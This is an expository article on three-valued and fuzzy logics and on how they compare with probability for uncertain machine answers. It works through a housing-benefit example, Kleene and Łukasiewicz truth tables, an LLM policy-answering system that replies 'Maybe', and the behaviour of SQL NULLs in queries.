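# Three-valued and fuzzy logic for uncertain machine answers, and the dispute with probability

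## What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Three-valued logics add a third truth value, such as "unknown" or "borderline", to true and false. Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Both belong to many-valued logic, a field that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz started in 1920. Their main rival, probability theory, treats every statement as either true or false and assigns a number to how likely it is to be true. All three are competing ways to handle statements that a machine must act on but cannot simply mark true or false.

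Suppose that a housing office runs an assistant, a program that reads application forms and decides who qualifies for a repair benefit. The office's rule is:

lives alone AND (over 65 OR disabled) AND home in poor repair AND NOT receives another grant

Vera is 70 and her home is plainly falling apart, but she doesn't answer whether she lives alone, has a disability or receives another grant. A program that can record only "yes" or "no" has to fill each gap with one of them, and a common choice is "no". *Borderline vs. unknown* (Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry, 2014) describes this policy, usually called the closed world assumption, which treats anything not stated to be true as false.

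The three blanks, each now treated as a "no", have different effects. The one on living alone gets Vera refused. The one on disability does no harm, since she is over 65 anyway. The one on other grants helps her, because the rule negates that condition, so a "no" counts in her favour. If she had skipped only that question, the assistant would have approved her based on an answer she never gave. Afterwards the office cannot tell her file from that of someone who answered "no" three times, so it does not know which refusals are based on evidence, or that one phone call about Vera's household might change the result.

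### Four reasons why neither word fits

In the simplest case, a fact is missing. The assistant has no entry for whether Vera lives alone, though she either does or doesn't, and the word "alone" is clear enough for the purpose.

Vagueness is different because it remains even when all the facts are known. An inspector may have listed every damp patch and loose tile in a house, and the assistant still cannot settle whether the house is "in poor repair". Words like "old" and "tall" are vague in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* gives the standard puzzle, the sorites paradox. If a person is old, then surely someone born a nanosecond later is old too. In two-valued logic, repeating that step enough times leads from a 90-year-old to the conclusion that a newborn is old. A yes-or-no assistant avoids the paradox by setting a cutoff somewhere, but then it gives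 opposite answers for two houses that differ by one tile.

Sometimes the question itself assumes something false. The form asks whether Vera's earlier grant has ended, but she never had one. Answering "yes" records a grant that didn't exist, and answering "no" makes the assistant treat her as still receiving it. Philosophers call this kind of assumption a presupposition. The encyclopedia's example is "Mary has stopped smoking" and "Mary hasn't stopped smoking", which both imply that Mary used to smoke. In classical logic, anything that follows from both a sentence and its negation must be a logical truth, but "Mary used to smoke" is not one. One solution is to hold that if she never smoked, both sentences lack a truth value or have a third one.

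Finally, the assistant may have too much information because its sources conflict. Vera's passport gives her age as 70, and her pension record gives it as 60. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap studied this situation by imagining a computer that collects statements from many users, who may not agree. Classical logic suits such a computer badly because it allows any conclusion to follow from a contradiction. The conflict over Vera's age would "prove", for example, that she receives another grant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disagreement between two users about one matter would force the computer to discard good information about an unrelated one.

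Each cause needs a different remedy. A phone call can supply the missing fact, but the vague word needs a policy or a judgement, the bad question needs rewriting, and the conflict needs someone to find out which record is wrong. A single extra value covering all four would also hide these differences. Researchers have never agreed on what the extra value means. Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, list six readings: possible, half-true, undefined, unknown, inconsistent and irrelevant. The choice of reading affects how a statement's value is calculated. An undefined part makes the whole statement undefined, whereas an irrelevant part is ignored and the remaining parts determine the value.

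### Bivalence and truth-functionality

Yes-or-no answers rest on the principle of bivalence, which holds that every statement is either true or false, and not both. Missing facts, vague words and false presuppositions seem to leave some statements with neither value, while conflicting sources can make a statement seem to have both.

Connectives are words, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", that build statements out of other statements. Classical logic treats them as truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If Vera lives alone, has no disability and receives no other grant, the rule gives the smallest of 1, max(1, 0), 1 and 1 − 0, which is 1, so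 she qualifies. Many connectives in ordinary language are not truth-functional. "The office refused her because the form was late" can be false even when the office refused her and the form was late.

Three-valued and fuzzy logics usually give up bivalence, the rule that every statement is either true or false, but keep truth-functionality, so the value of a compound statement can still be computed from the values of its parts. Probability keeps bivalence and gives up truth-functionality, since the probabilities of the parts don't generally determine the probability of the compound. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about truth-functionality, and a critic of "unknown" or of fuzzy degrees may not object to extra values as such.

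### Degree of truth and degree of belief

Ciucci and colleagues separate the two ideas with a table of four men that records whether each is tall and whether he is single. Paul's entry under "tall" is "borderline". His height is known, but the word "tall" is too vague to classify him either way. George's entry under "single" is "unknown". "Single" has a precise meaning, so George either is or is not single, but whoever filled in the table did not know which.

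A degree of truth applies to cases like Paul's and measures how far a statement holds when all the facts are known. Ciucci and Dubois suggest that if "he is tall" is true of a man of 1.80 m and false of a man of 1.60 m, one may call it half-true of a man of 1.70 m. A degree of belief applies to cases like George's and measures how confident someone is that a statement is true. Checking the marriage register moves the belief about George to 0 or 1, but measuring Paul again doesn't change how true it is that he is tall.

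Both scales run from 0 to 1, so they are easy to confuse. A value of 0.5 for "this home is in poor repair" may describe a house that the inspector knows thoroughly and finds middling, or a house that nobody has visited, in a street where half the buildings are ruins and half are new. The first house might merit half the benefit if the office paid in proportion to need, but half is wrong for the second whatever the inspector finds. Partial truth and uncertainty can also occur together, since an unvisited house may turn out to be middling.

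Didier Dubois and Henri Prade blame this confusion for much of the long controversy over fuzzy logic in artificial intelligence. Their *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001) distinguishes degrees of truth from degrees of belief by how they are calculated. Degrees of truth can usually be compositional, their word for truth-functional, but degrees of belief cannot.

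Probability is the best-known measure of degree of belief. Dubois (2011) names two traditions behind its numbers, frequencies and betting rates. A probability of 0.7 for "Vera lives alone" may mean that 70% of similar applicants live alone, or that 0.7 is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if she does. The same rules apply on either reading. The probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A. The probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B given that A is true. Suppose the assistant gives 0.7 to "lives alone" and 0.6 to "over 65". If age has no bearing on living alone, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If four in five people who live alone are over 65, it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The two original numbers are therefore not enough to determine the probability of both. Probabilities can also be checked against outcomes for calibration, which means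 that about 80% of the answers a machine gives at 80% should turn out right.

### Where the two families came from

Łukasiewicz introduced a third truth value to defend free will, not to deal with machines or even with ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014) credits him with the first rigorous formulation of many-valued logic, which he presented in two talks in Lwów in June 1920. His argument, which the Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* quotes, considers the statement that he will be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the next year, and assumes that nothing yet determines whether he will. If the statement were already true, his presence would be necessary; if it were already false, his presence would be impossible. Both contradict the assumption, so the statement must have a third value, which he wrote as ½ and called "the possible".

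The step from "it is true now" to "it has to happen" is doubtful. Many philosophers reply that a forecast can be true merely because the event does in fact follow, which takes away nobody's freedom. William of Ockham had also considered a third value centuries earlier, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he saw no need to give up bivalence to keep freedom. The logic outlasted the argument, and in 1922 Łukasiewicz extended it to infinitely many values between 0 and 1, about four decades before anyone spoke of fuzzy logic. By 1930 he preferred that version and compared its degrees of possibility to those of probability theory. He wrote that the relation between the two systems still had to be investigated.

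The American mathematician Stephen Kleene arrived at a third truth value in 1938 through his work on computation. A procedure that tests a statement may return "true", return "false", or run forever. The Open Logic Project's *Kleene logics* shows how the treatment of "and" depends on how the machine runs the tests for the two statements it joins. If the machine runs them one after the other, a test that never ends prevents any answer. If it runs them side by side, it can stop as soon as one returns "false", because the whole is then false whatever the other result. The side-by-side version makes it natural to read the third value as "unknown" instead of "undefined". Kleene suggested that reading in his 1952 textbook, and according to Ciucci and Dubois it is now the most common one outside the fuzzy logic community.

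Fuzzy logic grew out of *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), a paper by Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley. Zadeh observed that classes such as "tall men" have no precise criteria of membership, and proposed giving each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. For the class of numbers "much greater than 1", he offered grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500, and called such an assignment precise but subjective. He kept the idea separate from probability. The imprecision that interested him came from a lack of sharp criteria rather than from random variables, and he described the notion of a fuzzy set as "completely nonstatistical in nature".

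Zadeh also suggested setting two thresholds, so that an object belongs to the class if its grade reaches the upper one, does not belong if its grade is at or below the lower one, and has an indeterminate status in between. This gives a three-valued logic, for which he cited Kleene. But Kleene's middle value stood for a test that had returned no result, while Zadeh's stood for an object whose grade is known and falls between the thresholds.

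### The case for more values, and the doubts

Supporters of three-valued and fuzzy logic hold that "true" and "false" alone misdescribe much of what people and machines have to reason about. Zadeh considered sharp classes the exception. Dogs are animals and rocks are not, but starfish and bacteria are ambiguous cases, and he thought such imprecise classes were important in human thinking. In 1980 he expected fuzzy sets to become a standard tool for systems "too complex or too ill-defined" for conventional methods, and pointed to uses from industrial process control to medical diagnosis. The Russian logician Dmitri Bochvar published a three-valued logic in 1938, in which the third value marked meaningless statements. The abstract to an English translation, Bochvar's *Two Papers on Partial Predicate Calculus*, recommends his work to computer scientists on the grounds that nobody can guarantee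 that a program will return a value for every input.

A third value would help the benefit office immediately, because Vera's file would come out as "unknown" and go to someone who can ring her. Degrees of truth would give two houses that differ by one tile almost the same score.

Critics accept that a yes-or-no answer loses something but doubt that new truth values are the way to recover it. Ciucci and Dubois object that "unknown" describes the state of whoever is asking. People say "it is true" when they mean "I know that it is true", which makes "unknown" look like a third alternative to true and false, when it means that both remain possible. On this view, Vera's statement already has an ordinary truth value, and the assistant needs a way to record what it knows, or a rule for when to decline to answer. Adding a third value also means choosing a truth table for each connective. Ciucci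 and Dubois count 14 ways to define "and" on three values that agree with classical logic on true and false and never give a lower result for a higher input, and another 14 ways to define "if". For vague words, adding a "borderline" zone between 1.60 m and 1.80 m replaces one suspiciously sharp boundary with two.

The sentence "Vera lives alone or she does not live alone" illustrates the objection to truth-functionality. It is true whatever she left blank on the form. But both halves are unknown, and in both Łukasiewicz's and Kleene's tables, "unknown or unknown" is unknown.

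## What "unknown" does inside and, or and if

A logic that adds "unknown" to true and false still needs a rule for what value a compound statement gets when one of its parts is unknown. In *Elements of Formal Semantics*, a logic textbook for students of language, Martin (1987) calls this the projection problem and separates it from the question of what the third value means.

With three values, true (T), false (F) and unknown (U), a table for "and" has nine cells. Classical logic fixes the four cells in which neither part is unknown. Each of the other five can hold any of the three values, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible tables.

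Most of these would be useless to the benefit assistant. One sensible requirement is that the assistant should never have to take back a "true" or a "false" when a missing fact arrives. Da Ré, Szmuc and colleagues (2023), in *On three-valued presentations of classical logic*, list the tables that meet this requirement. "Unknown and true" becomes true if the unknown part turns out true, and false if it turns out false, so its cell has to hold U. The same goes for "true and unknown" and "unknown and unknown". But "unknown and false" and "false and unknown" are false whatever the missing fact is, so each of their cells can hold either F or U. That leaves four tables for "and" out of the 243, and three of the four are well known.

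### Strong Kleene logic

The strong Kleene table puts F in both open cells. The rule for every connective is to replace each U with true or false in every possible way, and give the compound a definite value only if all these completions agree. "Unknown or true" has two completions, "true or true" and "false or true". Both are true, so the cell holds T. "Unknown or false" can be true or false, so it stays U, as does "not unknown". Kleene defines "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so "if unknown then true" is T and "if unknown then false" is U.

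| A | B | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | U | U | T | U |
| T | F | F | T | F |
| U | T | U | T | T |
| U | U | U | U | U |
| U | F | F | U | U |
| F | T | F | T | T |
| F | U | F | U | T |
| F | F | F | F | T |

If U counts as ½, the minimum, maximum and subtraction rules of classical logic still apply. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, uses the same tables for AND, OR and NOT.

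Kleene's own argument, in his *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952), was about procedures. A procedure that computes "Q or R" can use the result that Q is true or false, but not the fact that Q is undefined, because a test that will never finish looks the same at every moment as one that has not finished yet. So if the procedure returns "true" while Q is undefined, it did not rely on Q and would have returned "true" whatever Q turned out to be. Kleene concluded that the third value is "not on a par with the other two". He called the tables that fit this limit regular. For "and", the regular tables are the same four that Da Ré and colleagues allow.

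Strong Kleene logic suits cases where U means "not known". If Vera's home is in good repair, she fails the benefit rule, and nobody needs to find out whether she lives alone. But the method evaluates one connective at a time, and the two U's in an "or" statement carry no record of whether they came from the same question. "Vera lives alone or she does not live alone" therefore comes out unknown.

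### Weak Kleene logic and left-to-right evaluation

In the weak Kleene tables, a compound formed with "and", "or" or "if" is U whenever any of its parts is U. Bochvar's logic of meaningless statements has these tables at its core. Martin compares the third value in these tables to an infection and finds that "meaningless" is the reading that fits it best. His examples include "Triangularity drinks procrastination", which is grammatical but applies a verb to something that cannot drink. Joining this sentence to a false one with "and" produces another meaningless sentence, rather than a false one.

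A scanning error on a benefit form might similarly put the town in the age box, leaving the assistant to evaluate "Leeds is over 65". A cautious designer might want that to invalidate the whole file, because one misplaced entry suggests that others are misplaced too.

To deal with paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", Bochvar assigned them the third value. With infectious tables alone, he could not state that a sentence is meaningless, because any statement containing it would be meaningless too. According to the Open Logic Project, he therefore added further operators, including one that yields true for an undefined statement and false for any other. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses weak Kleene tables to define "and" and "or" in a logic that takes its interpretations from a language model.

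John McCarthy, who created the programming language Lisp, fills the two open cells differently. In his logic, the third value stands for a run-time error or, more generally, a computation that has not produced a result. The logic evaluates the left part first, and the right part only if it still matters. "False and unknown" is therefore F, because the computation never reaches the unknown part, but "unknown and false" is U, because the computation gets stuck before it reaches "false". *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues, 2026) lists Ada, Haskell and OCaml among the programming languages that work this way.

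The three systems differ in only six cells. In every other cell with an unknown part, all three have U.

| Compound | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and F | F | U | U |
| F and U | F | U | F |
| U or T | T | U | U |
| T or U | T | U | T |
| if U then T | T | U | U |
| if F then U | T | U | T |

Programmers rely on the left-to-right order when they check that a record exists before reading it. Linguists have used the same table for presuppositions. If Vera never had an earlier grant, "Vera had an earlier grant, and it has ended" is false, even though "it has ended" lacks a truth value. In the opposite order, "Vera's earlier grant has ended, and she had one" sounds wrong from the start, and left-to-right evaluation gives it the third value.

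Strong Kleene tables can be used instead of left-to-right ones for some computations that are still running. Behaviour trees are plans in which each step of a robot's task returns success, failure or "running". *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) represents "running" as the third value and uses strong Kleene tables. That makes sense if the controller can check several steps at once, since one failure makes an "and" false even while the other steps are still running.

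Aldini and colleagues argue that none of the three tables for "or" describes a system whose parts run independently and can fail separately. If one branch has crashed and the other can continue, the system may stop or go on, depending on which branch it follows. Their version of "or" therefore allows both "error or true" and "true or error" to result in either error or true. The values of the parts no longer determine a single value for the whole, as they do in the three tables.

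### One benefit rule, three sets of answers

The assistant's rule requires an applicant to live alone, be over 65 or disabled, have a home in poor repair and receive no other grant. Vera's original file has blanks for household, disability and other grants. Suppose she then rings to say that she lives alone and has no other grant, but doesn't mention disability. A second applicant, Tom, is 50 and disabled, has a home in good repair and no other grant, and left the household question blank.

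| File | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, original form | U | U | U |
| Vera, after her call | T | U | T |
| Tom | F | U | U |

Under strong Kleene logic, the office can approve Vera after her call and refuse Tom without contacting him. Under weak Kleene logic, it has to ring Vera again about a disability that cannot affect her claim, since she is over 65. Left-to-right evaluation approves Vera but gets stuck on Tom's first condition and never reaches the one he fails. If the office moved "home in poor repair" to the front of the rule, the same program would refuse him immediately. Reordering the conditions to make the rule easier to read would then change who gets a decision, although the order of conditions joined by "and" doesn't matter in classical logic.

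Strong Kleene logic is the best of the three for missing answers. The other two can be right when a blank means something else, such as a corrupted form or a failed lookup.

### If, and the choice of what counts as valid

Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic has the same tables as strong Kleene logic for "and", "or" and "not". Its table for "if" differs only in the cell for "if U then U", which is T for Łukasiewicz and U for Kleene. If the two parts have values a and b, Łukasiewicz's conditional has the value min(1, 1 − a + b), which is 1 when both are ½. Martin traces this choice to intuitions about logical truth. "If Vera lives alone, then Vera lives alone" looks obviously true, but Kleene's table makes it unknown when her household is unknown.

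The same cell also covers unrelated statements. Suppose the office requires that if an applicant has a lodger, the lodger has signed the form, and Vera left both points blank. Kleene's table gives U, so someone should ask, but Łukasiewicz's gives T, so the assistant treats the requirement as met. A phone call may then reveal a lodger who hasn't signed, which changes "true" to "false". Łukasiewicz's conditional is risky for handling missing answers because it allows this kind of reversal, which the regular tables rule out. It makes more sense if ½ is a degree of truth, because "if A then B" is then wholly true whenever B is at least as true as A.

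Other conditionals are possible. A "natural" conditional agrees with classical logic on true and false, lets one infer B from A and "if A then B", and is assertable whenever B is at least as true as A. *Uniform Cut-free Bisequent Calculi for Three-valued Logics* (2024) counts 6 natural conditionals for logics in which only T is good enough to assert, and 24 for logics in which U is too. Łukasiewicz's conditional is one of the 6, but Kleene's isn't, because its "if U then U" fails the last condition.

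A designated value is a truth value that is good enough for assertion. An argument is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do. A formula is valid if it has a designated value whatever the values of its parts. Kleene and Łukasiewicz both designate only T.

Kleene's logic then has no valid formulas. The Open Logic Project proves this by giving every basic statement the value U. Each connective returns U when all its inputs are U, so every formula has the value U, which is not designated. The proof works for both the strong and the weak tables. It does not work for Łukasiewicz's logic because of the single cell in which "if" turns two U's into T. "If A then A" and "if A then (A or B)" are both valid there. "A or not A" is not valid, since it contains no "if" and still has the value U when A is U.

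An assistant can still reason in Kleene's logic, which has valid arguments even though it has no valid formulas. For example, "she is over 65 or disabled" and "she is not over 65" together imply "she is disabled", because the conclusion must be T whenever both premises are T. The assistant does lose the ability to assert anything when it has no facts.

The Logic of Paradox keeps the strong Kleene tables and changes only the definition of validity. F. G. Asenjo introduced it in 1966, and Graham Priest developed it from 1979, reading the third value as "both true and false". A statement that is both true and false is at least true, so this logic designates U as well as T. "A or not A" becomes valid because its lowest possible value is U.

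Every valid formula of classical logic is also valid in the Logic of Paradox. Suppose a formula came out as F while some of its parts were U. Under the strong Kleene tables, replacing each U with T or F never changes a definite result, so the formula would still be F and could not have been valid in classical logic.

Some familiar arguments fail as a result. Suppose Vera's passport and pension record give ages on different sides of 65, and she has no disability. If the assistant accepts both records, "Vera is over 65" is both true and false. "She is over 65 or disabled" then has the value U, and so does "she is not over 65". Both premises are designated, but the conclusion "she is disabled" is F, so the argument from the paragraph on Kleene's logic is invalid here. That is the right result when U means both true and false, since a clerical conflict about Vera's age is no evidence of a disability.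 The contradiction also doesn't prove that she receives another grant. For a blank answer, however, designating U would be a mistake. The assistant would treat "Vera lives alone" as good enough to assert just because nobody had filled in the box. A machine that handles both blanks and conflicts can't use one value for both, which is a reason to consider four-valued logic.

| | Kleene | Łukasiewicz | Logic of Paradox |
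|---|---|---|---|
| "if U then U" | U | T | U |
| Designated values | T | T | T and U |
| Valid formulas | none | some classical ones | all classical ones |
| From "A or B" and "not A", infer B | valid | valid | invalid |

Logicians can also combine parts of different three-valued logics. *On Three-Valued Dependence-Like Logics* (2026) puts the weak Kleene "if" into both strong Kleene logic and the Logic of Paradox. Da Ré and colleagues examine a definition of validity that sets different standards for premises and conclusions. Under this definition, an argument is valid if premises that are all T never lead to conclusions that are all F, so a conclusion may be U. Strong Kleene, weak Kleene and left-to-right tables then all validate exactly the same inferences as classical logic. However, a conclusion that is only U does not qualify as a premise for the next step, and logicians disagree about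 whether such a logic supports Cut, the classical rule for chaining inferences together.

### A system that answers "Maybe"

In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) built an assistant much like the one in the housing office. A user describes a situation and asks a question about a written policy. The system replies "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", or asks a follow-up question. It uses strong Kleene logic, with the third value named "Maybe".

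The system first compares the user's question with the policy text and returns "irrelevant" if they are too dissimilar. Llama 3, a large language model with 70 billion parameters, then breaks the policy into yes-or-no questions, guided by 20 worked examples in its prompt. If this produces five or more questions, the model also checks each new one for relevance and drops the irrelevant ones.

Next, the language model combines the questions into a formula using "and", "or" and "not". It does this several times. The program then groups logically equivalent formulas and uses the shortest formula from the largest group.

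A smaller language model, RoBERTa-large, turns each question into a statement and decides whether the user's description implies it (True), contradicts it (False) or does neither (Maybe). The system uses answers from earlier in the conversation directly.

Ordinary code then evaluates the formula with the strong Kleene tables. True means "yes" and False means "no". If the result is Maybe, the code discards every part of the formula that already has a definite value, searches the rest from the top down, and asks the first open question it finds. With Vera's original form, it would discard "over 65 or disabled", which is already true, and ask about her household or her other grants, but never about a disability. Under weak Kleene logic, that part would still be unknown, so the code could ask about a disability unnecessarily.

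Before choosing Llama 3, Erwin and colleagues tested four language models on 193 policies for which people had written the correct formulas. When given the right questions, the 70-billion-parameter model produced a formula equivalent to the correct one about 92% of the time. When the models also had to write the questions, the best one did so about 40% to 45% of the time.

The main test used ShARC, a collection of 32,436 conversation steps based on 948 passages from government websites. At each step, a system chooses one of the four types of reply. Micro accuracy is the share of all steps it gets right. Macro accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each of the four types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

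| ShARC data | Micro accuracy, "Maybe" system | Best score in the comparison | Macro accuracy, "Maybe" system | Best score in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set (2,270 steps) | 79.0% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 83.2% |
| Test set (8,276 steps) | 70.2% | 77.9% | 72.8% | 81.2% |

On the test set, the system came fourth of eleven in micro accuracy and sixth in macro accuracy. Its rivals had trained on thousands of ShARC examples, whereas the modules that write its questions and formulas saw only 20. But Erwin and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on ShARC data, so the system as a whole relied on more than those 20 examples. They didn't test the system with different truth tables or without "Maybe", so we can't tell from the scores how much the third value contributed.

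The system made about 470 mistakes on the development set, and Erwin and colleagues inspected 160 of them by hand. The formula was wrong in 29% of these cases, the judgement about what the user had said in 28%, and the breakdown into questions in 19%. A correct truth table can't prevent these errors, because it is applied to the wrong formula or the wrong values. Disagreement among the sampled formulas was also a weak sign of error, since the formulas were all equivalent in 97.5% of the correct predictions and 87.4% of the incorrect ones.

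In 36% of the inspected cases, the system's reply was arguably right and the official answer doubtful. One policy exempted items from tax if the seller sold them to a charity. The official answers often assumed that the user was selling to a charity, which the user hadn't said. The system asked, "Are you selling the item to an eligible charity?" ShARC's scoring marked that reply wrong every time. Erwin and colleagues connect such cases with the closed world assumption. If a benchmark's official answers rest on guesses about missing facts, a system that asks for those facts will lose points.

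They advise against using the system for real benefit decisions in its current form, and expect that more complex policies will need a more expressive logic. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) also has a language model translate policies into logical rules, but handles gaps differently. When a query is incomplete, its system reasons with defaults and returns the most likely outcome. Vera would get a decision without a phone call, but the decision could depend on something she never said.

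## Fifty years of "unknown" in database queries

SQL is a language for querying relational databases, which store information in tables of rows and columns. It uses the strong Kleene truth tables for AND, OR and NOT, and is the largest practical test of any three-valued logic.

The third value comes from NULL, which marks a missing value in a table. Any comparison with NULL gives the truth value "unknown", though NULL itself is not a truth value. If Vera's age is NULL, then "age > 65" is unknown. C. J. Date, a leading critic of nulls, explains in O'Reilly's *What's Wrong with Nulls?* that if nobody knows a value, nobody can know whether it is greater than another. Even "NULL = NULL" is unknown, because two missing ages may or may not be the same.

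Edgar Codd, who created the relational model at IBM, proposed this approach in the 1970s. SQL, which became an international standard in 1987, adopted it with a single marker, NULL. Codd later wanted two markers, "unknown" and "not applicable". Celko, in *NULLs*, illustrates the difference with the eye colour of a man wearing sunglasses, which is unknown, and that of a car, which is not applicable. SQL kept its single NULL. Darwen (2012), in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, calls the result "a disaster" and notes that Codd's two markers would have required a four-valued logic.

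### Three ways to subtract one table from another

Suppose the housing office wants a list of applicants who hold no other grant. Table R contains the applicants' reference numbers, and table S contains the reference numbers of people with another grant. R holds 1 and NULL, because one applicant's number is missing. S holds only NULL, because a clerk recorded a grant without its holder's number. The office needs R minus S, and SQL has three natural ways to ask for it:

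- NOT IN keeps an entry of R if it is not in S.
- NOT EXISTS keeps an entry of R if a search of S for an equal entry finds no rows.
- EXCEPT removes from R every entry that also appears in S.

If neither table had nulls or duplicates, all three queries would give the same result. Ricciotti and Cheney (2020) point out in *A Formalisation of SQL with Nulls* that with these two tables, NOT IN returns nothing, NOT EXISTS returns all of R, and EXCEPT returns only 1.

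NOT IN compares 1 with NULL, the only entry in S. "1 = NULL" is unknown, so "1 is in S" is unknown, and so is "1 is not in S". The WHERE clause keeps a row only if its condition is true, so it drops 1. It also drops the NULL in R, because "NULL = NULL" is unknown.

NOT EXISTS makes the same comparisons in an inner query with its own WHERE clause. For applicant 1, the inner query looks for rows of S equal to 1. The comparison is unknown, so the inner WHERE clause drops the row and the query returns nothing. EXISTS checks only whether the inner query returned any rows, so EXISTS is false and NOT EXISTS is true. Applicant 1 therefore stays in the result, and the NULL stays for the same reason.

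EXCEPT instead treats NULL as a symbol equal to itself, so the NULL in S removes the NULL in R and leaves 1.

If the missing entry in S stands for a real reference number, that number could be 1. The office then can't be certain that either applicant has no other grant, and only NOT IN avoids listing someone by mistake. Kleene's tables guard against such mistakes, but NOT EXISTS loses this protection because its inner query turns "unknown" into "no rows found" before NOT is applied. In *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, Guagliardo and Libkin call some of SQL's answers "just plain wrong" and explain that SQL puts efficiency ahead of finding the answers that hold however the missing values are filled in.

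NOT IN is safe here but can be useless in practice. If S held thousands of numbers and a single NULL, NOT IN would still return nobody, because the condition would be false for every applicant whose number appears in S and unknown for everyone else.

Even specialists can overlook such effects. *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2023) discusses a pair of queries that other researchers had used as an easy example of equivalence. One query lists the distinct values in a column, and the other first matches the column with itself. If the column contains only NULL, the first query returns NULL and the second returns nothing. The researchers' proof was correct because they had limited their work to databases without nulls, but the equivalence fails in ordinary SQL.

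A condition that looks like a logical truth can also remove rows. Ricciotti and Cheney give the example "A = B OR A <> B", where "<>" means "is not equal to". This condition drops every row in which A or B is missing, for the same reason that "Vera lives alone or she does not live alone" comes out unknown.

### Unknown as false and unknown as true

A WHERE clause treats unknown like false, but a constraint treats it like true. A constraint is a rule that stored data must satisfy, and SQL rejects a row only if the constraint is false. Suppose the office adds a constraint that applicants must be at least 18. The database accepts a form with no age on it, but a query for applicants aged 18 or over leaves that form out.

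A WHERE clause designates only T, as Kleene's logic does, while a constraint designates both T and U, as the Logic of Paradox does. Both rules suit the office, which shouldn't pay people whose eligibility it hasn't established but needs to store incomplete forms while it waits for answers. Programmers have difficulty remembering which rule applies, especially since other parts of SQL add more rules.

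| Where NULL occurs | What SQL does |
|---|---|
| Condition in a WHERE clause | Treats unknown like false |
| Constraint | Treats unknown like true |
| Grouping rows, or EXCEPT | Treats two NULLs as equal |
| 30 + NULL | Returns NULL |
| Sum of a column containing 30 and NULL | Ignores the NULL and returns 30 |

### One marker with many meanings

In 1975, a committee of the American standards body ANSI suggested 14 interpretations of a null. For *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (2022), Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues asked people who work with databases what they take a null to mean. Their online survey ran for four months and attracted 175 participants, 73% of them practitioners, and 94 finished it. More than 80% of respondents came across NULL often or regularly.

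Participants could select several of eight descriptions, which Toussaint and colleagues grouped into five meanings, or add their own.

| Meaning of NULL | Share who selected it |
|---|---|
| The value does not exist, or the field does not apply | over 85% |
| Nothing is known about the value | 64% |
| The value exists but is unknown | nearly 40% |
| The data is dirty, or there is a bug | nearly 35% |
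| The value exists and is a known constant | 16% |

Participants in the survey selected 23 different combinations of uses for NULL, a figure sometimes miscited as the number of uses. The most common combination, "does not apply" together with "nothing is known", accounted for only about 20% of responses.

SQL's rule for comparisons best fits a value that exists but is unknown, a meaning that fewer than half the respondents selected. If Vera never had an earlier grant, its end date is NULL, and "the grant ended before 2020" evaluates to unknown. There is no date to find, yet this result suggests that the office could settle the matter by calling her.

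With separate markers, the office would know when to ring, but it might still be unclear how queries should behave. Toussaint and colleagues tried to predict whether participants would agree with SQL's results, using their backgrounds and the meanings they had selected for NULL. Three machine-learning methods did no better than always guessing the most common response. The sample was small enough to hide a weak connection, but the result does not support the idea that people who agree on what NULL means will want the same answers.

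Participants in the survey also saw small tables and queries, and built the results they wanted. For each query without negation, more than 90% built the same result as SQL. For NOT IN, only 15.4% did, and 84.5% wanted more rows. For NOT EXISTS, 78.3% agreed with SQL. Most participants therefore preferred the method that could put an applicant on the list by mistake. People get no explanation for the rows NOT IN leaves out, which may be part of why they dislike it. Toussaint and colleagues suggest that a system could keep the present rules and show users how nulls affected the answer.

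### The same queries in Boolean logic

Libkin and Peterfreund proved that SQL can express its queries without a third truth value. In their simplest alternative, a comparison with NULL is false instead of unknown, and AND, OR and NOT work as in Boolean logic. QUEL, a query language from 1976, had already used Boolean logic for nulls.

Their theorem covers the core of the 1999 SQL standard, including totals, grouping and recursive queries. Every standard query has an equivalent under the Boolean rules, and vice versa, and the equivalent is longer by at most a constant factor. If a database has no nulls, the same query gives the same result under both sets of rules. For a smaller part of SQL, without grouping or totals, Ricciotti and Cheney produced a computer-checked proof that three-valued logic adds no expressive power.

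The translation relies on IS NULL, a test that is always either true or false. If someone's age is missing, the Boolean rules make "age > 65" false and "NOT (age > 65)" true. In standard SQL, both are unknown. A programmer can get the Boolean result in standard SQL by writing "age IS NULL OR NOT (age > 65)". Under the Boolean rules, "age IS NOT NULL AND NOT (age > 65)" selects the same rows that "NOT (age > 65)" selects in standard SQL.

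For longer conditions, the translation into standard SQL builds two versions of every part: a "true version", which is true in standard SQL exactly when the part is true under the Boolean rules, and a "false version", which is true exactly when the part is false under those rules. The true version of "NOT A" is therefore the false version of A. The false version of "A OR B" joins the false versions of A and B with AND, because an OR is false only when both its parts are false.

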